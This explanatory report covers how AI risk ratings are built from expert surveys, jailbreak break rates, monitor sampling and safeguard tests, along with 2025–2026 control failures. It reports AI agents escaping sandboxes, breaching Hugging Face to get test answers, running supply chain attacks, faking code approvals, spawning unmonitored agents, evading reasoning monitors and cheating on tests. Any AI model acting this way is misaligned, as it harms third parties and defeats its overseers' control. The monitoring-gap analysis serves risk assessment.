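Most forecasters expected AI to help considerably, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also does not show what later models can do.

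The superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the three groups ranked in the same order in more than three quarters of resamplings of the data.

In the epidemic study, forecasters had made the opposite error. Most thought that AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Because forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory, an assessor cannot correct for both errors by raising or lowering every estimate.

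This early result also raises doubts about the conditional forecasts. The median expert said the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. But the 77 forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed after o3 had passed it gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028. The comparison is rough, because they were a different group and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. It suggests that people may change their estimates less after an event happens than experts' conditional forecasts imply.

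Analysts can use such tests to give more weight to experts who do well on them. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts include questions whose answers they know but the experts do not. They check how often the true values fall within each expert's ranges, and how narrow those ranges are. Experts who give narrow ranges that usually contain the answer receive the most weight, and those who do badly may receive none.

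In a simpler comparison of the same kind, Parry and colleagues scored all 77 forecasters on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the 15 most accurate. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% in this group and 0.3% in the whole sample. After everyone learned the result, the top group's median fell to 0.10%, and the median of all who answered again fell to 0.2%. The forecasters who were more accurate about the trial tended to give somewhat lower estimates, but the difference was small compared with the spread across the whole sample, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

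Cooke's method is also limited here because the test questions must resemble the real one. Someone who predicts laboratory results well may have no special insight into how many people want to start an epidemic. The forecasters' ranges became much narrower in the second survey, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so the narrower ranges may not be more accurate.

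Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens would do little to show which forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the first is right and 86% if the second is, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the lower figure. Even a century without one would favour it by only about three to one, and the risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long. Righetti cites an earlier report that makes the same point about bioterrorism, that checking forecasts of rare events against the past gives little information.

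This problem affects the questions about catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological catastrophe than specialists in biological risk. The two groups were closest on natural pandemics, with medians of 1% and 0.85%, and history offers some guide to those. The superforecasters' better record elsewhere is a reason to take their lower figures on engineered pandemics seriously, but it does not show that the specialists are wrong.

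### The staff survey behind one of Anthropic's ratings

Companies also ask their own employees for their judgements. For example, a simple survey of 16 staff supported Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research in February 2026. METR concluded in its original review that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. METR's earlier research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

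Anthropic also made an error in its summary of the survey, counting a question one person had left blank as a negative answer. METR published an updated review alongside the original, covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

With so few people, the correction matters less than the sample size. Suppose 15 randomly chosen employees all say a model cannot replace a researcher. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 18% of the whole staff could think it can. Counting a 16th "no" would lower this limit only to 17%. A larger survey could lower it much further, but would not correct a mistaken impression of the model that most employees shared.

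The survey also left out a risk that METR pointed out. AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, and this could also contribute to a catastrophe. An accurate answer about full automation would not establish how likely a catastrophe from this earlier speedup is.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating in Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence given there. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

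### Choosing when experts cannot agree

Better surveys and more careful weighting can narrow some disagreements, but others concern how the catastrophe would happen. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly. Chin notes that some risks arise from feedback between many systems rather than from a simple sequence of steps. Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps does not suit these risks well. Even experts who use similar models can reach very different results, as Righetti observes of two studies of nuclear terrorism.

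Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on how to model events or what probabilities to assign. Analysts then often keep the full range of estimates instead of averaging them, and look for a decision that works reasonably well across that range.

Suppose that a company could spend $50 million a year on extra controls against a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. Experts put the yearly chance without these controls at anything from 0.1% to 5%. They also disagree about whether the controls would remove 90% of the risk or only 10%. The table shows the expected yearly cost in each case, including the price of the controls:

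| Yearly chance | Risk removed by controls | Cost without controls | Cost with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | $100 million | $60 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | $100 million | $140 million |
| 5% | 90% | $5,000 million | $550 million |
| 5% | 10% | $5,000 million | $4,550 million |

The controls are worth buying in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the company wastes $40 million by buying them. If it doesn't buy them, it could lose up to $4,450 million compared with buying them. Analysts use the term "regret" for the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in the same case. Buying the controls has the smaller maximum regret, so a company that uses this rule would buy them without having to decide which expert is right.

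In this example, controls that remove 90% of the risk pay for themselves whenever the yearly chance is above about 0.06%. Every expert's estimate is above that, so further argument about likelihood would not change the decision. If the controls remove only 10%, the threshold is 0.5%, which lies inside the experts' range. Testing the controls first would therefore be more useful to the company than another survey about likelihood.

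This method compares only the listed options and cases. A third option, such as delaying the release, might be better than both, and the table would not show this.

The $100 billion figure also needs a basis, and insurers have experience estimating such losses. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers given a detailed scenario can estimate its cost without first agreeing on its probability, so the exercise is useful for the impact half of a risk score.

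Insurers would mainly see the losses their policies cover, so a government would have to add uninsured deaths and damage. It could also ask for two loss estimates for each scenario, one with the AI developer's controls working and one with them switched off. The difference would show how much of the loss depends on the controls, but estimating the chance that they fail would still require separate evidence.

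## What tests of safeguards can show

Developers and outside testers get some of this evidence by testing the models. They test what a model can do, or help people do, with its safeguards off to inform the inherent score, and they try to get past the safeguards to inform the residual score.

A test that combines what a model knows with how often it refuses is hard to use for scoring risk before controls (inherent risk) or after them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red risk zones. Two of its tests measured both what a model knew about hazardous biology or chemistry and how often it refused to provide that knowledge, and each produced a single zone rating. A model could do well on such a test because it knows little, or because it knows a lot and refuses. If someone removes the refusals, only the second model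 becomes dangerous, so the two should have different inherent risk scores.

### A trial of what novices can do with AI

Researchers call the extra ability that people get from a model "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 4 of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Most of the 77 forecasters overestimated the result. The models had no safety classifiers running, so the trial is evidence about the inherent score.

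The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 11, which is more than the width of a likelihood band on the UK grid.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

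In estimating bioterrorism risk, Righetti assumed that the share of science graduates who could make a virus would rise by ten percentage points with AI. The trial does not rule out an increase of this size, because at the top of its interval AI would raise success from 6.6% to about 17%. However, the trial's novices and simplified tasks did not closely match the people and work in Righetti's scenario.

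People with AI did better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers chose the method after seeing the results.

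The trial could understate the danger, because the participants were not skilled at using AI. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. It could also overstate the danger, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent, but it is of little use for scoring a model released in late 2026.

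### Simulated attacks with the classifiers off

Tests without human participants are quicker to repeat on new models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs some of its tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to find out what a model can do without these filters. AISI notes that the public does not get models in this form.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A dozen runs are enough to show that a model usually succeeds at a task, because a model with a true success rate below about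 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

It is harder to infer from the simulation what would happen on a real network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack, including the absence of security staff watching the network and a configuration error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. The summary of another AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. The score is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for what a real attacker could do.

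AISI has also examined what models do without being asked. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, tampering with software that other people rely on and that was outside the scope of the exercise. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

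The 29.2% rate comes from runs that all gave GPT-6 Astra a security task. Most users' conversations do not include one, so the rate does not measure the chance that the model would attack someone in ordinary use. The model also often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. A different reply might have produced a different rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, the model still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally.

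AISI tested both models in the same simulations, so the comparison between them is more informative than either model's attack rate alone. GPT-6 Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor could reasonably give the newer model a higher inherent score for misalignment based on this result, without knowing how often either model would attack in practice. To set the residual score, the assessor would still need evidence about the classifiers, the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the model) and the monitoring.

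### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

When AISI tests safeguards, it leaves them on and measures how long its experts need to get past them. The experts look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

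Making safeguards take forty times as much effort to defeat does not necessarily cut the risk to one fortieth. In the invented example, the malicious user works with the model for several weeks, so an obstacle that takes several hours to overcome might not deter them. But few malicious users are as skilled as AISI's experts, and the longer they take, the more chance the company has to notice them. To convert hours into a failure probability, an assessor would need to know how many attackers would give up or lose their accounts in that time, which a test by experts does not measure.

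Hours of expert work can also stop being the right measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers could automate the search too, they might need much less work to break a safeguard that takes an expert a day.

### From one attempt to fifty

Break rates are closer to what a risk register needs. The AI testing company Gray Swan publishes these rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons from a model. It takes its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. In November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had break rates of 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had rates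 of 5.7% and 6.2%.

A low rate per attempt can become a high one for a persistent attacker. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1.4% rate and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%.

| Model and type of misuse | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
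| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% | Over 99% |

Gray Swan's own contest figures suggest that real attempts are not independent. In its November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 50 messages would have a 76% chance of at least one break. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the gap probably also reflects differences in skill. The 51% in the table is therefore probably too high for an average person and too low for an expert.

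Monitoring can also stop an attacker before the fiftieth attempt. Suppose staff have a 5% chance of closing the account after each failed attempt, and the attacker cannot open another. The chance of a break within 50 attempts then falls from 51% to about 21%. A developer that reports only the break rate leaves out this benefit. Most of the benefit disappears if the attacker can easily open a new account.

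A break rate also leaves out how much the attacker gains from a break. One successful attempt might produce a single useful answer, while a universal jailbreak could provide weeks of help. In discussing safeguards for its Fable 5 model, Anthropic noted that the industry has no agreed framework for describing jailbreak severity. An assessor therefore cannot just replace the 10% failure probability in the invented register with 1.4%. The entry should be the probability that an attacker gets enough help to build the weapon, which could be higher than 1.4% if the attacker makes many attempts, or lower if one break is not enough.

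GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that some developers and researchers have begun exploring structured ways to turn the results of safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk.

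Attackers can also choose among models. In the November contest, break rates ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one break would be 14% for the hardest model and nearly 100% for the easiest. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. Strong safeguards on one model reduce its developer's contribution to the risk, but they reduce the absolute risk less if a similarly capable model is easier to break.

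### What a clean record proves

If a control's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A control that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Finding no failures in 300 trials is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. When testers find no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

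| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If a control fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. Three hundred trials without a failure cannot rule out a 1% failure rate. The true rate could also be far below 1%, but showing that would take more trials.

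This calculation works only if the trials are a representative sample of the attempts the control will face. Testers can take a random sample of ordinary requests, but determined attackers look for weak points and change their approach when they fail. A filter could handle 300 randomly chosen requests correctly and still fail against the one kind of request an attacker has learned to use.

Some tests are not meant to be representative. OpenAI, for example, checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Such checks are worthwhile because an update can reopen an old weakness. But if a model resists 300 known jailbreaks, an assessor cannot use the formula to calculate an upper limit on the success rate of new ones.

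Skilled testers who adapt as an attacker would can provide better evidence than a random sample. If they work for months without finding a way through, a less skilled attacker would probably fail too. No simple formula converts the testers' failure into a probability that an attacker would succeed, because that probability depends on how the testers compare with the attackers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

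Most tests involve hundreds or thousands of requests, while a popular model handles billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that is refused once may get a harmful answer if sent again. The researchers therefore estimate the chance that each request produces the harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did so in a single attempt.

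Most requests have a tiny chance of success, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest chance. As people send more requests, the highest chance among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues found that this rise often follows a regular pattern, which they could extend beyond the requests they had tested.

An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose that a company tests 1,000 requests. The best request in a typical hundred has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, or 10⁻⁴, and the best in the whole thousand has a 1 in 1,000 chance, or 10⁻³. A tenfold increase in requests has reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another quarter:

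| Number of requests | Size of exponent | Chance for the best request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

If the company had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, it would very probably have seen and reported no harmful answers. The forecast is that among 100,000 requests, there may be one that gets a harmful answer about once in every 50 tries. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test instead of using only two points.

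The total risk can be high even if no single request is very effective. When each request i has its own chance of success, pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked their method by predicting results for larger sets of requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts for the most effective request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A tenfold error is large enough to move a risk by one or two bands on the UK grid.

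The sets in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, so forecasts for billions of requests would go well beyond what the researchers have checked. The researchers also assumed that future requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt. The method therefore helps with small samples but does not make them representative.

### Models that recognise tests

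A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which could make test results misleading however many runs the testers carry out. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the runs it takes to be real. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of all runs, and more runs would only make that estimate more precise. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in use would be 5%.

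AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply chain results, according to Help Net Security. The direction of the error is unclear. GPT-6 Astra might have attacked less often because it suspected a test, or more often because it recognised that the targets were not real. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

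Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide the agent's location. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI has also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, so a high score may not always mean that a model has the skill being tested.

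Whether a model recognizes a test matters less when it succeeds at something difficult, because it must have the ability either way. OpenAI told its Astra-class models to evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, and found that they could. This does not mean that they would try without instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security restrictions. OpenAI also thought that the problem might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Even so, a developer of such a model would find it harder to argue, as Anthropic did in its August report, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

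Blocking classifiers are easier to test in this respect, because a tester and an attacker who send the same text through the same filter should get much the same result. The company still has to make sure that the attacker's text goes through that filter.

### Whether the control is running

A design test measures how well a control works when it is on. An operating test checks whether the right version is on for everyone it is supposed to cover. Break rates and expert attacks are mainly design tests.

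In its February 2026 report, Anthropic described its filters for biological and chemical weapons as "assessed via bug bounties and other red teaming", meaning that people inside and outside the company had tried to get past them. Testers who attack a filtered version of a model cannot discover that another version has no filter, as happened with many contractors' chats. Anthropic also exempts some users from the filters after checking each one, so a test of the filters in use has to distinguish approved exemptions from mistakes.

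The results of a design test can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards. A test from last month may therefore describe a filter that the company has since replaced with a better or worse one.

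Operating tests are usually simpler than design tests because the company does not have to predict what attackers will do. It can set the filter to block a harmless test message, then send that message through each of its products every day to check that it is blocked. It can also take a random sample of real conversations and check whether the filter ran on each one. If it ran on all 300, the company can be 95% confident that the filter fails to run on at most about 1% of conversations. The formula works much better here than for attacks because the company can sample its own traffic at random.

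A random sample can miss a small group of users. If the filter is off for one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such conversations. Attackers might be concentrated in that group, so the company should test each product and type of account separately. Better still, it could record for each conversation whether the filter ran, using software that would keep working if the filter failed.

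## What control failures in 2025 and 2026 did to the ratings

Anthropic had no reliable record of this kind for part of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Its biological weapons filters were off for that traffic the whole time, and Anthropic didn't know this when it published a rating of the risk in February 2026. During 2026 Anthropic also found gaps in its monitoring of models inside the company, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be closed.

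### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block biological weapons content in May 2025. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

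The fault was a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. Anyone who checked the logs would therefore have found no dangerous requests from contractors, just as they would if the filters were working and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

The earlier formula for dormant failures does not fit this case because these filters never ran on the contractors' traffic, so they were unavailable there 100% of the time. One test message sent through the platform on the first day could have revealed the fault.

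Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors. It acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models, and that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one, where a job in red-teaming would have been enough.

Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" in February, while the filters were off. It later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report had therefore missed a way to reach the model, as well as misestimating the filters. Better evidence on how well the filters resisted jailbreaks would not have corrected that omission.

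### What the retrospective review found

Anthropic then used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had sent for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read some of them:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
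| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence that no careful individual did. If a malicious contractor had produced 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. Such a contractor would also have been hardest to spot among the red-teamers, because their job included asking for dangerous information. The result also depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

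The argument from short conversations has a similar weakness. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains the reasoning, which is that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks, not a few exchanges. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, so someone could have split a long project into many short conversations that each looked harmless. Anthropic gives much the same reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which lets it look for patterns across requests.

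Anthropic found no misuse but still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The higher rating is consistent with that finding if it also allows for undiscovered gaps, and Anthropic wrote that the discovery of the fault made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. A fault in one filter can therefore lead an assessor to give other controls less credit, at least until someone checks that they are running.

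In April 2026, a tip from outside Anthropic revealed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, which was available through the key for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the route had been open for several weeks by then. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

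### How much internal use the monitors read

A company may also leave gaps in coverage on purpose. Monitoring every action that models take on behalf of staff is expensive, so Anthropic reads samples of some traffic. Its August report describes two automated monitors, both Claude models. One reads only a model's output, including its written reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt. Mowshowitz quotes the sampling rates, which vary by a factor of thousands.

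The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also gives the chance that a monitor samples at least one of several separate events. A monitor that samples 0.2% of events has an even chance of sampling at least one after about 346 events, because 1 − 0.998³⁴⁶ is 0.50. The table gives the equivalent figures for each rate. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

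| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Events for an even chance | Events for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% | 3 | 11 |
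| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 346 | About 1,500 |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | About 3,500 | About 15,000 |

The categories overlap because the monitor that reads prompts also reads everything the other monitor flags. Output with extended reasoning therefore has a better chance of a full review than the 0.2% rate implies. Roughly half of the text that passes through agent scaffolds reaches the fuller monitor at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The rates apply to most internal users, but not all.

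These rates matter for Anthropic's Claim 5, which relies on a misaligned model needing several attempts and the monitors catching at least one. If a model makes ten separate attempts in traffic with a 25% sampling rate, the chance that a monitor reads at least one is 94%. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is 2%. The strength of the claim therefore depends mostly on where the attempts happen, which a single overall coverage figure would hide.

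A monitor can also read a harmful action and fail to recognise it. Anthropic runs a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the genuine cases. Researchers then read around 50 of the remaining records each week. Suppose, for illustration, that the first stage recognises 80% of the harmful actions it reads and the second stage keeps half of those. The chance of detecting each event falls from 0.2% to 0.08%, and it takes about 870 events instead of 346 to reach a 50% chance of detection.

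One advantage of random sampling is that a model cannot know which actions a monitor will read. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Anthropic also does not monitor steps in which a model does not use a tool, reasoning that such steps cannot be dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that a model could use them to plan or to persuade someone, and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review.

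When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, neither named the ones the company already knew about. This is limited reassurance, since a model trying to evade the monitors could have withheld them. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, but those weaknesses were still there.

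### Agents found by the damage they did

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident involving unmonitored AI agents. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI or cover it with automated monitors. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and these were also unmonitored. Staff discovered the additional agents when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

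Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It cannot confirm this because the monitors kept no record of what the agent did. An assessor would rate a mistake very differently from deliberate sabotage, but without that record the event could be either.

The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing the permission checks. These make another such accident less likely, but the company's monitors still do not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. If the blocking controls failed in an unmonitored area, an agent that bypassed the checks could again go unnoticed unless it caused visible damage.

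### The Hugging Face breach

Developers rely on containment most heavily when they test a model's ability to attack computers, because they turn off its usual safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models were set to refuse less often and were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The test relied on a sandbox to keep the models away from real targets.

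The agents escaped by using a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once on the internet, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the breach and contacted OpenAI, as the columnist Parmy Olson recounts in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*.

The breach should change two entries in a risk register. The models were better at finding vulnerabilities than the test's design had allowed for, which raises the inherent score. The sandbox was also easier to escape, which raises the residual score further. Olson points out that a sandbox is software and can contain bugs, which models are getting better at finding. The chance that it fails therefore depends on the model inside. A sandbox that held last year's model through thousands of runs could fail with this year's, even if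 its code hasn't changed.

People disagreed about what kind of failure it was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the models as "rogue". She argued that they were carrying out a task with a faulty measure of success, using access that people had given them. Her view affects whether an assessor records the event under misalignment or under bad test design, but not the estimate of how well the sandbox worked.

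### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's test environment had been left open to the internet by mistake, so the models did not need to break out. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as the tests required.

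The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. When the models found evidence that they did, they may have interpreted it to fit their belief that everything was simulated. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic also thinks the models were reckless, because they took harmful actions on the real internet to solve an exercise. The misleading prompts make it harder to estimate how often a model would do this if it knew the systems were real.

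Anthropic concluded that it had "largely been relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished, so a single configuration error removed nearly all the protection.

The number 141,006 is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz takes it to be the number of runs in these evaluations in which a model had unintended access to the open internet, which would mean one reported incident per 47,000 such runs. If it covers all the runs Anthropic reviewed, including those in closed environments, fewer runs had internet access and the rate of incidents among them was higher. An assessor should settle this before using one in 47,000 as a failure rate. Even on Mowshowitz's reading, the rate would be a poor guide to what models do with internet access, because many of them may never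 have noticed they had it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's live tests

AISI deliberately gave several models internet access and ran one challenge 122 times across them between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the live internet without anyone telling it to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

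In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software that other people use. It chose the wrong project after a keyword search, registered accounts through an anonymising network, and hid the code inside a real bug fix. It then used a second account to fake someone else's approval of the change.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and with so few runs the true rate for this challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Unlike most of the other incidents, this one has a known number of trials, so it gives a proper rate. But the rate combines several models, and calculating one for Mythos 5 from its 17 actions would require knowing how many of the runs it took part in. The models also had their cyber safeguards off.

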